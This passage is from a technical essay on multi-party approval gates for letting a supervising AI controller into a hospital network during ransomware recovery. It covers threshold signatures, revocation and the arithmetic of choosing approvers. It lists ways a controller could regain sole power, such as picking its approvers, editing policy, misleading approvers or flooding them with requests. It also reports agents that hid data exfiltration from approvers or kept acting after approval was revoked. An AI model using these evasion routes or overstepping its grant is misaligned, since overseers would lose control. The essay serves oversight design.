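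The gate cannot check the purpose either. A controller with permission to read network logs could use them to report which nurses browse the web at night, without touching a forbidden system. Writing the purpose down lets approvers judge the request and helps investigators recognise that kind of misuse. Machines can, however, enforce the list of systems and actions. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) puts the purpose and the list in one signed token, which holds a free-text intent, the permitted tools, limits on sending data out of the network and a cap on how many times agents may pass the task on. HDP records these limits but doesn't enforce them, so the pharmacy server has to refuse any command that is not on the list.

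Expiry times stop people from saving a grant for later. Thieves used approvals collected in advance when they robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Drift in 2026. An old grant can also do harm by accident. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) lists expired evidence and a replaced policy among the changes that can occur between a proposal and the action. By the next evening, technicians may have rebuilt the pharmacy server by hand, and a controller using yesterday's grant would overwrite their work. The start time matters if staff must prepare first, for example by switching the infusion pumps to manual control.

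The gate issues a one-time number for each request and accepts it only once, which keeps approvals for different requests separate. This number is different from the secret nonces that approvers use to compute a signature. Suppose the medical director approves a request at 02:12, the technician cancels it, and the head of security approves an identical request at 03:30. Without a shared number, somebody could combine the two approvals to make it look as if a quorum had approved a single request. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) requires all the approvers in one attempt to sign the same number, and forbids whoever presents their approvals from choosing it.

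OpenZeppelin's *The Notorious Bug Digest #9* describes a rule-swapping flaw that auditors found in a pre-release version of the company's software for accounts on the Stellar blockchain. An account could have a strict rule that required three of five signers and set a daily spending limit, and a loose rule that let a single signer make transfers. The signers signed the transfer but not the rule number, so the party that collected their signatures could change "rule 1" to "rule 2" before submitting them, and the transfer would go through with no spending limit. The fix was to have everyone sign a hash of the transfer and the rule number together.

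The hospital would be exposed in the same way if the controller needed one approver to read a printer log but two to access the pharmacy. A threshold signature has k, the number of approvers required, built into the key, so the danger is a gate that also trusts a second key with a lower threshold.

### Two signatures, neither enough alone

The gate acts on a command only if it has both of the following:

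1. The controller's own signature on the command.
2. A live grant that covers the command, contains the controller's key and carries valid approvals from at least k approvers.

The controller's key never counts towards k. With 2-of-3 approval, the combinations work out as follows.

| Who acts | What they can produce | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The controller alone | Its own signature | The gate stays shut |
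| One approver alone | One approval | The gate stays shut |
| The controller and one approver | The controller's signature and one approval | The gate stays shut |
| Two approvers without the controller | A valid grant | The gate stays shut until the controller signs |
| A thief with a copied grant | A valid grant | The gate stays shut |
| A thief with the controller's key | The controller's signature | The gate stays shut unless a grant is live |
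| The controller and two approvers | Both parts | The gate opens, within the grant's limits |

The controller's key does not count toward the k required approvals. If it did, the controller would need to win over only k − 1 approvers. Under a 2-of-3 rule, that would make each approver a single point of failure against the party the hospital most needs to guard against. The controller's signature instead prevents two corrupt approvers from using a grant to bring in another AI under the controller's name, and it makes each command traceable to the controller if something later goes wrong.

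In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, Fernandez (2026) divides power in a similar way for an AI agent that has halted and needs permission to resume. The system assembles the evidence, a person adds a decision, and the person's signature covers both. The system can't forge the signature, and any change the person makes to the evidence is detectable. With two signers required, all 2,000 attempts using one stolen key failed. The two-signer rule guarantees that result, so the experiment mainly shows that the code follows the rule. Unlike in this design, the hospital's own monitoring systems should assemble the evidence, because a controller that prepares the evidence for its own access can mislead every approver at once.

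### Indirect routes back to sole power

The controller can't sign for the approvers, but it may be able to influence who they are, what they see or how the gate counts them.

| How the controller could regain sole power | Rule that closes the route |
| --- | --- |
| It chooses which approvers to ask | The gate keeps the list and sends every request to everyone on it |
| It lowers the threshold or edits the policy | At least k current approvers must sign any change, and no grant may cover one |
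| It runs the approval screen | The hospital's own software draws the screen from the exact text of the grant |
| It renews its own grant | A renewal is a new request, with new evidence and new approvals |
| It creates extra approver identities | Existing approvers must sign each enrolment, and the gate rejects duplicate keys |
| It alters the gate once inside | The gate, its policy and the approvers' devices lie outside the scope of every grant |
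| It floods approvers with requests | The gate caps requests and stops accepting them after repeated refusals |

Some of these changes would look like ordinary maintenance. A controller repairing the network at 03:00 might report a fault in the gate's software, offer to fix it, and suggest adding two more approvers so that help arrives faster next time. Both proposals could be sensible, but the hospital can consider them the next day, after the controller has left.

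Schrock points out that an operator who cannot forge an approver's signature may still enrol its own key under that approver's name. The draft therefore requires the organisation to sign the list of approvers with a key it holds or, if the operator runs the list, requires a countersignature from the organisation's administrator or a quorum of existing approvers. Rejecting duplicate keys catches one key enrolled under two names, but only a careful check at enrolment can catch one person, or one copied agent, with two keys.

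Approvers decide based on what the screen shows them. In one test by Kodathala and colleagues, a compromised agent emailed a report to the user's boss, as requested, but added a hidden copy to an attacker's address. The researchers showed the request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when the agent wrote the description, and all 15 refused it when trusted software generated the screen from the actual command. Across the wider set of attacks, the trusted screen raised the share the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. Flooding the approver with requests was harder to stop, and succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver even with limits in place.

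### EP-QUORUM as a worked specification

*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) sets out many of these rules precisely enough to program. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper in the format internet engineers use for proposals. This one is an individual draft from the company EMILIA Protocol, Inc., not a standard.

For the pharmacy, the hospital would write a policy that requires two approvals, lists the approvers and their roles, and sets a time window, which defaults to 15 minutes. The gate checks that the policy is well formed and that every signature is valid and covers this exact action. Every signer must be on the list in the right role, and no person or key may appear twice. There must be enough approvals, all within the window. Two further checks apply if the approvers must sign in a set order. The gate stays shut if any check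 fails or if there is anything it can't interpret. Ransomware that takes the list of approvers offline could therefore also block the supervising AI from helping, unless the hospital has a separate emergency route.

EP-QUORUM counts only human approvers, so the hospital would need a third person in place of the local AI agent that watches traffic. The agent could still raise the alarm. Nobody may approve their own request, so if the head of security asked for the controller, both of the other approvers would have to agree, and the 2-of-3 rule would become 2-of-2. It would be better to let the night technician, who isn't on the list of approvers, send requests.

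The 15-minute window also has a drawback. If the medical director signs at 02:14 and the head of security wakes at 02:31, the director has to sign again. But the window also means that an attacker who has obtained one approval has only 15 minutes to get the next one. The window relies on the times written in the approvals, which somebody could backdate, so the gate needs its own clock too.

Schrock warns that whoever coordinates the approvals can tell approvers different things. Each approver signs a separate copy of the request, so the medical director could read that patients are in danger while the head of security reads that this is a drill, and both signatures would be valid. Under Schrock's drafts, the requester's stated reason, if there is one, must be identical in every copy, and the checking software should flag differences, though older software may not detect them. The hospital's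 gate can also refuse approvals whose evidence digests differ. However, a controller that can phone the approvers can still tell each of them something different without changing the signed request.

Schrock also recommends that, for the most valuable actions, people sign in order and see the earlier decisions. This makes it harder to mislead them separately. However, a medical director who sees that the head of security has already agreed may look less closely, which would weaken the second judgment the hospital wanted from having two approvers.

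The September version withdraws an earlier claim that the signatures showed who had signed first. Each approver used to sign a digest of the previous approver's request, but someone could prepare all the requests in advance and collect the signatures in reverse. Now each approver signs a digest that includes the previous approver's signature. The new method has no formal proof yet, and the three programs that check it come from one team, so their agreement is weak evidence.

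A split key alone does not satisfy the draft, because each holder of a share must also go through the approval procedure. The draft warns that a larger quorum can make review worse if each member relies on the others to read the request. It advises reserving quorums for rare and serious actions and recording how long each approver takes, since an approval two seconds after the request appeared suggests that the approver did not read it.

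### One grant at entry or approval for each grave action

EP-QUORUM ties each quorum to one exact action. The hospital could require a quorum for giving the controller access, or for each action the controller takes afterwards.

A single grant at entry is quick because the approvers decide once, and the controller then has two hours to work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds the same design in coding tools that let users approve a whole session at the start. But the controller can go beyond what the approvers had in mind through a series of steps that each look reasonable. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes four kinds of drift: in the data an agent uses, the tools it calls, the systems and people it affects, and how long the effects last. A controller restoring pharmacy records might open the related billing records, borrow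 an administrator's tool to do so, change a setting at the hospital's supplier, and leave a monitoring program behind.

Asking for approval of every action is not a realistic alternative. If the controller took 400 actions in its two hours, each of two approvers would face a request every 18 seconds. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) timed 80 volunteers as they judged requests from an office agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. With a full log of the agent's actions, the median decision took 38.6 seconds, so 400 requests would take more than four hours. With only a short description, it took 16.3 seconds, which would just about keep pace, but those volunteers approved 55% of the forbidden requests.

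Approving one step at a time also misses harm that builds up over several. In an example from the same paper, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoices into a report and later asks to send that report to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the last request looks harmless by itself. Volunteers who saw the original instruction and the full log approved 32.5% of forbidden requests, and those who also saw a one-sentence account of the combined effect approved 24.2%. The study was too small to show that the extra sentence helped, but it gave much clearer evidence that showing people more than a short description helps. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% with the short description to 85.8% with the fullest display.

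The hospital can combine the two approaches by requiring one grant for entry and a new quorum for grave actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by reversibility and potential damage. Reading a log would need no further approval. Overwriting the pharmacy database, changing a dose, sending records outside the hospital or creating an account would each need two new approvals. Changing the gate would stay forbidden no matter who approved it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system that runs scientific computing jobs, already works roughly like this, though with one approver. Its agents can read logs freely, but by default they must ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

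The hospital must define these categories itself, because a controller that classifies its own actions can label none of them grave. The gate must also keep running totals, or the controller could export 10,000 patient records in a thousand small batches that each fall below the limit.

A sandbox, an isolated area where a program can't affect anything outside, would reduce the number of approval requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut approval prompts in its coding agent by 84%. The controller could rebuild the database on an isolated copy and ask for approval only when it was ready to replace the live one. This works if the sandbox is isolated and somebody has set it up before the emergency.

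Fresh approval helps only if the gate compares it with what the controller does. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security notices about approval failures in three AI agent products, all since fixed by their makers. In 12, the product carried out something the approval didn't cover, such as a command with hidden arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of a script, and the product went ahead anyway.

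A gate can also wrongly allow an action if it checks each field separately. Suppose there are two approvals for restoring the database. The one for Monday's backup is live, but the approvers have withdrawn the one for Tuesday's. If the gate checks whether any approval is live, and then whether any approval matches Tuesday's backup, both checks pass even though no live approval covers Tuesday's backup. The gate has to find one approval that meets every condition at the moment of the action.

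### Taking access back

Approvers may discover at 03:15 that the alert was false, so they need a way to revoke the grant before it expires. Telling the controller to stop is not enough. In Santos-Grueiro's experiments, the instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held, and then the approval or one of the conditions changed partway through the task. When nobody told the agent, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without valid authority in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. A prompt notice reduced these counts to one and zero, but two smaller models still acted without valid authority in 10 and 15 runs. When the service itself checked for current authority, no unauthorized changes went through.

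The check must also be up to date. Santos-Grueiro shows that if the gate gives the controller a pass that the pharmacy server accepts for five minutes, the pass can still work after revocation, until it expires. A signed grant checked offline has the same problem because it contains no record of a later revocation.

It makes sense for revocation to need fewer approvers than admission. If two of three approvers must agree to expel the controller and it has fooled two of them, the third can't stop it, even after seeing what is happening. But if one approver can revoke access, an attacker who compromises that approver could expel a controller the hospital badly needs. The ransomware attackers would have a strong motive to try this, and an expulsion halfway through the restoration could leave the pharmacy worse off than before.

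To avoid both problems, a hospital must set r, the number of approvers needed to revoke, within two limits. It must be at least two, so that one compromised approver cannot expel the controller. It must also be no more than n − k, so that if k approvers wrongly admit the controller and stand by their decision, the others can expel it. With 2-of-3 admission, n − k is one, so no value of r meets both limits. With 3-of-5 admission, n − k is two, so the hospital can let any two approvers revoke. Those two would also need the power to block new grants for a time, since the other three could sign a new one.

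A hospital with only three approvers could instead let any one of them pause the controller for 15 minutes. During the pause, the controller could finish or undo its current step but start nothing new. The other two approvers could end the pause early, and the approver who called it could not call another under the same grant. These limits would keep a compromised approver from delaying the restoration by more than 15 minutes, while still giving an honest one up to 15 minutes to persuade the others. If the other two were corrupt, they could end the pause immediately, so the hospital would still need someone outside the group who could unplug the server.

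In the receipts draft, an approver's signed denial before admission permanently ends that attempt. If a 2-of-3 rule applied this strictly, one compromised approver could block every request, which is the weakness that made 3-of-3 unattractive. EP-QUORUM instead treats one member's denial as evidence for the organisation to weigh. The hospital could show the denial and its reasons to the other two approvers and still let those two approve the request.

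Revocation stops further actions, but it can't retrieve patient records that the controller has already sent elsewhere. Approvers therefore need to see a request to send data out before the data leaves, even if the entry grant already lets the controller read it.

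## Choosing the number of approvers and the threshold

The hospital still has to choose its numbers. One approach is to decide what the rule must survive and then count. Suppose that on the worst night up to b approvers are dishonest and up to a honest ones are absent. A dishonest approver can sign a bad request or refuse a good one, so the rule has to meet two conditions:

1. The dishonest approvers cannot let the controller in by themselves, so k is at least b + 1.
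2. The honest approvers who are present can let it in without help, so n − a − b is at least k.

Together these conditions mean n must be at least 2b + a + 1. To survive two dishonest approvers and one absence, the hospital needs 3-of-6. A forged request then gets at most two signatures, and a genuine one gets three even if one approver is asleep and two refuse. To survive one dishonest approver and one absence at once, the hospital needs 2-of-4 rather than 2-of-3.

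A copied key share does less damage than a corrupt approver, because the share's owner can still sign genuine requests. The second condition then only requires n − a to be at least k, so 3-of-4 is enough for two copied shares and one absence. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* recommends n = 2k − 1 with lost and copied shares in mind. Under 3-of-5, if accidents destroy two shares and thieves copy two of the other three, the owners can still use the key and the thieves can't. But if the two approvers whose shares were copied also refused to sign, only one willing signer would be left.

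Any k approvers can admit the controller, and any n − k + 1 can block it, because their refusal leaves only k − 1. A 3-of-6 rule therefore takes three approvers to admit and four to block, while a 5-of-7 rule takes five and three. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* applies this count to a blockchain system in which any three of twelve council members can restart operations, so the system stops only if ten refuse. L2BEAT, which rates the security of such systems, doubts that the three could run the necessary machinery in time. The hospital could likewise rely on people who might be unable to act in time if it lists approvers who have never opened the approval screen.

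### Two grants that contradict each other

Under a 3-of-6 threshold, three approvers could sign a grant to restore the pharmacy from Monday's backup while the other three sign one for Tuesday's. Any two groups of k approvers out of n share at least 2k − n members. Only a dishonest member would sign both grants, so contradictory grants are impossible only if 2k − n is greater than b, the number of dishonest approvers.

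Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, worked this out for servers that store copies of signed data. With n servers, f of them faulty, they set the quorum at (n + f + 1)/2, rounded up, so that any two quorums share at least one working server. For six approvers, two of them dishonest, the threshold would be 5-of-6, and two refusals would block approval. Meeting all three conditions takes at least 3b + 2a + 1 approvers, where b is the number of dishonest approvers and a the number absent. For two dishonest approvers and one absence, the hospital would need 6-of-9 instead of 3-of-6.

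Most hospitals can avoid this burden by having the gate accept only one live grant at a time. The overlap matters where several gates accept approvals from the same people and can't communicate with each other, for example when an attack has cut the link between two sites.

### How often each rule fails

Worst-case counting doesn't show how likely the worst case is. To estimate that, we can assume that approvers fail independently, and that each is absent 5% of the time and subverted 2% of the time, meaning they will sign a bad request. The percentages are invented, but they let us compare the rules.

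Under 3-of-3, a genuine request succeeds only if everyone is available, so it fails with probability 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Under 3-of-5 it fails only if at least three approvers are absent:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.0012, or 0.12%.

The 10 is the number of ways to pick three absentees from five approvers, and the 5 is the number of ways to pick four. The calculation for wrongful admission is similar, except that it uses 2% instead of 5% and k approvers must be subverted.

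| Rule | Genuine request fails through absence | The same, if subverted approvers also refuse | Wrongful admission of a bad request | Average wait | Chance of waiting over two hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 1.4% | 0.12% | 0.83 hours | 5% |
| 3-of-3 | 14% | 20% | 0.0008% | 1.83 hours | 35% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.31% | 0.008% | 0.78 hours | 2% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.38% | 0.97% | 0.0000065% | 1.09 hours | 6% |

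The 3-of-3 rule gives strong protection against wrongful admission, but one lost phone blocks approval. The International Association for Cryptologic Research had a similar problem in 2025, when one trustee lost a key and the association could not read its election results. Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 improves every column but requires training, equipping and waking up two more people.

The results are sensitive to the 5% absence rate. If the rate is 20% at night, genuine requests under 3-of-5 fail 5.8% of the time, fifty times as often as in the table. A hospital that measures availability over the whole week will therefore overestimate it at night, when ransomware gangs prefer to attack.

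Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, did the same arithmetic for the councils that can override the software of rollups, which are systems that process transactions outside the main chain. *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025) assumes that each member has a 10% chance of being "broken", meaning that the member both signs wrong things and fails to sign right ones. A 4-of-7 council then fails 0.27% of the time. A 6-of-8 council does the wrong thing only 0.0023% of the time but fails to do the right thing 3.8% of the time. To compensate for the slower council, Buterin suggests letting any single member delay withdrawals for a week or two while the others gather. This works for money but not for a pharmacy whose systems have been encrypted.

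### How long the approvals take

The waiting times in the table assume that everyone gets the request at once and that reply times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, so most replies come fairly quickly and a few take several hours. With five approvers, the first reply takes 1/5 of an hour on average, the next a further 1/4, and the third a further 1/3, for a total of 0.78 hours. Under 3-of-3, the total is 1/3 + 1/2 + 1, or 1.83 hours, because the hospital has to wait for the slowest person. Getting any three approvals from five people is quicker than getting one from a single named person, which takes an hour on average.

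A time limit on approvals makes the threshold harder to meet. If each approval lapses after 15 minutes, the default in EP-QUORUM, then under 2-of-3 the second approval arrives before the first lapses in only 39% of cases. Under 3-of-5, the other two approvals arrive before the first lapses in only 21% of cases. The hospital should first ask who is available, and start the 15 minutes once enough approvers are at their screens.

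The exponential model is probably too optimistic, because it treats reply times as independent when most of the approvers sleep at the same hours. The rule also needs a deadline after which the hospital tries something else. L2BEAT points out that an outage limited to a million years is technically temporary, so a useful standard has to name a much shorter limit.

### Weighing one failure against the other

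A blocked request and a wrongful admission rarely cost the same. The expected loss per request is the sum of two products:

- the share of requests that are genuine × the chance of blocking one × the cost of blocking it
- the share of requests that are bad × the chance of a wrongful admission × its cost

Suppose that one request in ten is bad and that admitting a bad request does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a genuine one. Over 1,000 requests, the 2-of-3 rule does as much harm as blocking 125 genuine requests, nearly all of it through wrongful admissions. The equivalent figure for 3-of-3 is 129, nearly all from blocking genuine requests, and for 3-of-5 it is about 9.

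Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, gives the best threshold directly. Let u be the chance that an approver fails to sign a genuine request and v the chance that an approver signs a bad one. Let C be the stakes on the bad side (the share of bad requests times the cost of a wrongful admission) divided by the stakes on the genuine side (the share of genuine requests times the cost of blocking one). Then compute

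K = [ln C + n·ln((1 − v)/u)] / ln[(1 − u)(1 − v)/(u·v)]

and round up. In the example u is 0.05, v is 0.02 and C is about 111. For five approvers K is 2.87, so the best threshold is three. For seven it is 3.74, so 4-of-7 is better than the 5-of-7 in the table.

The hospital needs only a rough estimate of C, because with five approvers and these error rates, three is the best threshold for any C between 0.3 and 279. Above 279, the extra safety of requiring four approvals outweighs the genuine requests it would block.

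In the example, each added approver raises the formula's K by 0.44, so the threshold k should go up by one for every two or three approvers added. It has to go up because, with k fixed, a larger committee accepts more proposals, both good and bad, as Sah and Stiglitz (1988) explain in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*. Going from 3-of-5 to 3-of-7 raises the chance of wrongful admission from 0.008% to 0.026%.

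Adding approvers also takes more of the approvers' and patients' time. Sah and Stiglitz note that if evaluation were free, a large enough committee could make perfect decisions. In the hospital example, 5-of-7 has a lower expected loss than 3-of-5, but it takes about 19 minutes longer on average. The smaller group is the better choice if the loss from each hour of delay is more than about 2% of the loss from a blocked request.

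All this assumes that people judge just as carefully in a large group as in a small one. Sah and Stiglitz make the same assumption, though they acknowledge that an organisation's structure would generally affect its members' errors. Schrock warns that members of a large group may instead rely on one another. A 5-of-7 rule can tolerate some loss of care, since each approver's chance of signing a bad request could rise from 2% to about 8% before the rule became as weak as 3-of-5, but that margin disappears if the approvers stop judging separately.

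### When one cause reaches every approver

Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance that a single cause subverts all the approvers at once, such as a forged alert they all believe or a flaw in the software on all their phones. No threshold helps in that case, because the same cause would produce every signature required.

| Rule | Wrongful admission, independent approvers | Wrongful admission with the common cause | Loss over 1,000 requests, independent | Loss with the common cause |
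| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-of-3 | 0.12% | 0.62% | 125 | 624 |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0008% | 0.50% | 129 | 629 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.008% | 0.51% | 9 | 509 |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0000065% | 0.50% | 3 | 503 |

The common cause keeps every row at or above 0.5%. It hardly changes which threshold is best, but it makes the choice matter much less. Moving from 3-of-5 to 5-of-7 now reduces the loss by about 1%, whereas halving the probability of the common cause would reduce it by nearly half. The other kind of failure has a similar minimum. If the paging system is down 1% of the time, at least 1% of genuine requests fail under any rule.

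Reliability engineers describe this with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from common causes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies it to AI systems that audit other AI systems. The paper reports that under IEC 61508, a safety standard for industrial electronics, the expected beta factor is 0.5% to 5% for equipment of deliberately different designs. In the hospital example, the beta factor is about 20%, because 0.5 points of each approver's 2.5% chance of being subverted are shared. Even at 5%, the hospital's floor would be 0.12%, sixteen times the figure for 3-of-5 with independent approvers.

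Another way to measure the problem is to ask how many independent approvers a correlated group is worth. If r is the correlation between two approvers' errors, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)·r).

The effective number of approvers equals n at r = 0 and falls to one at r = 1. At r = 0.5, three approvers count as 1.5, five as 1.67 and a hundred as 1.98, and the number never exceeds 2 however many the hospital appoints. This is a serious concern for AI approvers, because Ghanem and Al-Bander cite one measurement in which nine AI judges counted as about two.

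The effective number is a useful warning but a poor guide to the chance of wrongful admission, because the same correlation can arise in different ways. In the common-cause example, r is about 0.2, and seven approvers who must all agree still let the controller in wrongly 0.5% of the time. The same correlation could also arise if bad requests varied in how convincing they were, with a few fooling many approvers and most fooling almost nobody. Under the beta-binomial, a standard model of such variation, all seven approvers would sign only 0.014% of the time. Extra approvers help with this kind of variation but not with a cause that fools everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander likewise note that a measured correlation sets only an upper limit on the floor.

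When shared blind spots set a floor on the miss rate, adding one approver of a different kind helps more than adding many of the same kind. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider reviewers who each miss 10% of faults. Two unrelated reviewers both miss a fault 1% of the time. If reviewers of the same type share a blind spot covering more than 1% of faults, no number of them can match that pair. For the hospital, this could mean adding a pharmacist who goes downstairs and looks at the server.

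Approvers that share nothing can still fail together, though. In a software experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Ghanem and Al-Bander recount, 27 programs written separately to one specification failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Later theory explained this by assuming that some inputs are hard for everyone. A controller that argues well for its own admission could be hard for every approver in the same way.

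### Counting sources instead of signatures

If the hospital knows what its approvers rely on, it can look for common causes of failure before they do any harm. For this purpose, *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, by Jun He and Deying Yu, defines an "epistemic cut" as the smallest number of underlying faults that can together affect enough approvers to meet the threshold.

To find the epistemic cut, the hospital lists possible faults and the approvers each one reaches. In the 3-of-5 example, three reviewers share a stale data source, so the cut is one, even though corrupting the vote by bribery would take three people. If only two reviewers shared the source, the cut would be two, because reaching a third reviewer would take another fault. If all five used separate sources and shared no other fault, the cut would be three. The cut can never exceed the threshold k, since k separate mistakes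 are always enough to meet it.

He and Yu prove that adding approvers to a weak quorum cannot raise the cut if the threshold stays the same. Any three approvers who could pass a request before can still pass it, and the stale source still reaches the same three reviewers. New approvers can only create new ways for a bad request to succeed. To raise the cut, the hospital has to give approvers separate sources or raise the threshold, and a higher threshold helps only if it exceeds the number of approvers the fault reaches.

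He and Yu also simulated a 2-of-3 rule with a fault in the evidence. Three copies of the same model reading the same faulty evidence approved 97.3% of unsafe actions. Giving the reviewers different model labels only reduced this to 96.8%, but having copies of one model read three separate sources, only one of which was faulty, reduced it to 6.7%. The simulation tests the arithmetic, not AI judgment, because each reviewer was a random draw with a preset chance of passing the fault on. He and Yu have prepared 120 tasks for testing real models, each with three evidence packages, any one of which is sufficient.

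Separate sources also raised the share of cases with a split vote from 26% to 91%. The hospital could treat a split vote as a warning. If the head of security approves after reading the alert and the pharmacist refuses after looking at a working server, somebody should find out why they disagree before a third person breaks the tie.

An incomplete list of faults can make the cut look higher than it is, because finding another shared dependency can lower the cut or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. In one of He and Yu's examples, two reviewers use different data services, so the cut appears to be two. Both services query the same database, however, so the cut is actually one. He and Yu recommend treating unknown sources as shared and having the gate refuse an otherwise valid vote if the cut is too low. Approvers would then have to record what they had read, and a dishonest one could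 lie about it.

### Weights and departments

A plain count treats all approvers alike. *Optimal Design of Systems Subject to Two Types of Error* finds conditions under which a k-of-n count is the best way to combine fallible components, but a hospital may have good reason to use a different rule.

An organization can give some approvers more weight than others. In Shamir's example, a company gives its president three shares, each vice-president two and other executives one, and any three shares can sign a cheque. The president can then sign alone, which is convenient but brings back the single point of failure. If a hospital gave its medical director two votes and four others one each, with a threshold of three votes, the number of people who would have to collude would fall from three to two. *Robust and Automated Reconfiguration of Byzantine Wide-Area Replication* (2026) bases its safety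 test for weighted groups of servers on the combined weight of the f heaviest members, since those might be the faulty ones. The hospital's threshold should similarly exceed the combined weight of its b heaviest approvers.

Another option is to require one approver from each of several departments. *Optimal Assignment of Components to a Two-Stage k-Out-of-n System* studies rules of this form, where each part of a k-of-n system has its own k-of-n rule. If the hospital has six approvers, two each from the medical, pharmacy and security departments, it could accept any three or require one from each department.

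| | Any three of six | One from each department |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine request fails through absence | 0.009% | 0.75% |
| Wrongful admission, independent approvers | 0.015% | 0.006% |
| Wrongful admission if each department also has a 0.5% chance of falling as a whole | 0.14% | 0.009% |

With independent approvers, the department rule is a poor trade-off because it cuts wrongful admissions by a bit more than half but makes genuine requests fail almost ninety times as often. It becomes worthwhile when members of a department tend to fail together, perhaps because they share a mail server or a manager. Malkhi and Reiter likewise count a cluster of servers as one member when its servers are likely to fail together. Grouping does not protect against a forged alert that reaches all three departments.

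The department rule also gives each department a veto. A looser rule avoids that by limiting how many seats one party may hold. The 6-of-8 councils that Buterin describes must have at least three members from outside the company that runs the rollup, so the company can hold at most five seats and can't reach six votes alone. Base, a rollup built by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, uses a rule of this type. Its upgrades need approval from at least 75% of a group that includes Coinbase and 11 independent entities. For the hospital, a 3-of-5 rule with at most two approvers per department would prevent any department from admitting or blocking the controller alone.

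### Bribes, favours and silence

The calculations so far assume that approvers are subverted at a fixed rate, but an attacker who stands to gain a lot will subvert them more often. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, by Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, separates two questions about blockchains that also apply here. How much of a system an attacker must control to subvert it is a mathematical question, but asking how likely an attacker is to control that much makes no sense without a model of what it would cost.

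In a simple model for the hospital, an approver who would lose $1 million in pay and reputation if caught, and who expects a 50% chance of being caught, should want at least $500,000 to sign a bad request. Bribing three such approvers would cost at least $1.5 million. If a threshold signature hides who signed, and nobody keeps a reliable record, the chance of getting caught might drop to 10% and the total price to $300,000. A visible list of signers therefore makes approvers more expensive to bribe, as well as helping investigators afterwards, although it also lets a briber see whom to approach.

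A higher threshold also forces the attacker to make more offers, any of which could be reported. If 30% of the people approached would report the offer, an attacker has a 70% chance of approaching one person without being reported, but only a 34% chance of approaching three. Adding approvers without raising k helps the attacker, who can pick the neediest three from a longer list.

Paying approvers not to act is often cheaper than paying them to act. L2BEAT's *Stages update* describes how the foundation behind the rollup OP Mainnet could have stolen users' funds even though a council could stop it if 10 of its 13 members agreed. The foundation would switch the system to a mode in which only it could submit results, pay four council members not to act, submit a false result and wait seven days. Raising the threshold to 13-of-13 would make this attack easier, since the foundation would need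 to pay only one member.

A ransomware gang could use the same method to keep the controller out. It would have to pay one approver to stay silent under 3-of-3, and three under 3-of-5 or 5-of-7. Under the department rule, it would need only the two from one department. Staying silent is also less risky for the person who takes the money, because a phone left on mute looks like an accident. The hospital can reduce the risk of being blocked by paging substitutes in random order when approvers don't answer, as long as the substitutes were on the list beforehand and the threshold stays the same.

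The controller might win over approvers without offering money, by promising the pharmacy manager that the pharmacy will come first in the next repair, or by regularly saving each department time. The hospital may also encourage approval if it blames approvers for delaying help but never for letting the controller in without good reason. AI approvers have no salary to protect, and an attacker who persuades one copy of a model can probably persuade the others with the same argument, so three copies on the list would be about as hard to win over as one.

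## Generating, storing and replacing key shares

A 3-of-5 rule forces an attacker to win over three approvers only if each approver holds one share and nobody else can access it. One corrupt person may be enough if that person made the shares, backs them up or runs the computers that store them.

### Making the shares without a dealer

The easiest way to create a group key is to trust a dealer to split it into shares and then delete the original, but the hospital can't confirm the deletion. Ruffing and Nick, in *Distributed Key Generation for FROST*, point out that a compromised dealer can forge any signature. *It's a Cold Day in Developer Hell* notes that FROST's reference description doesn't specify how approvers get their shares and sets out only the dealer's method, in an appendix.

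In distributed key generation, each approver acts as the dealer for their own line, and the group's line is the sum of these lines. The three lines in this table add up to 7 + 3x modulo 11, so they produce the same shares as the worked signing example.

| Line | Sent to approver 1 | Sent to approver 2 | Sent to approver 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approver 1: 4 + 2x | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Approver 2: 1 + 4x | 5 | 9 | 2 |
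| Approver 3: 2 + 8x | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Share (column total) | 10 | 2 | 5 |

In a simple example, the key is 7, the sum of 4, 1 and 2. Each approver knows only one of those three numbers, so nobody ever holds the whole key.

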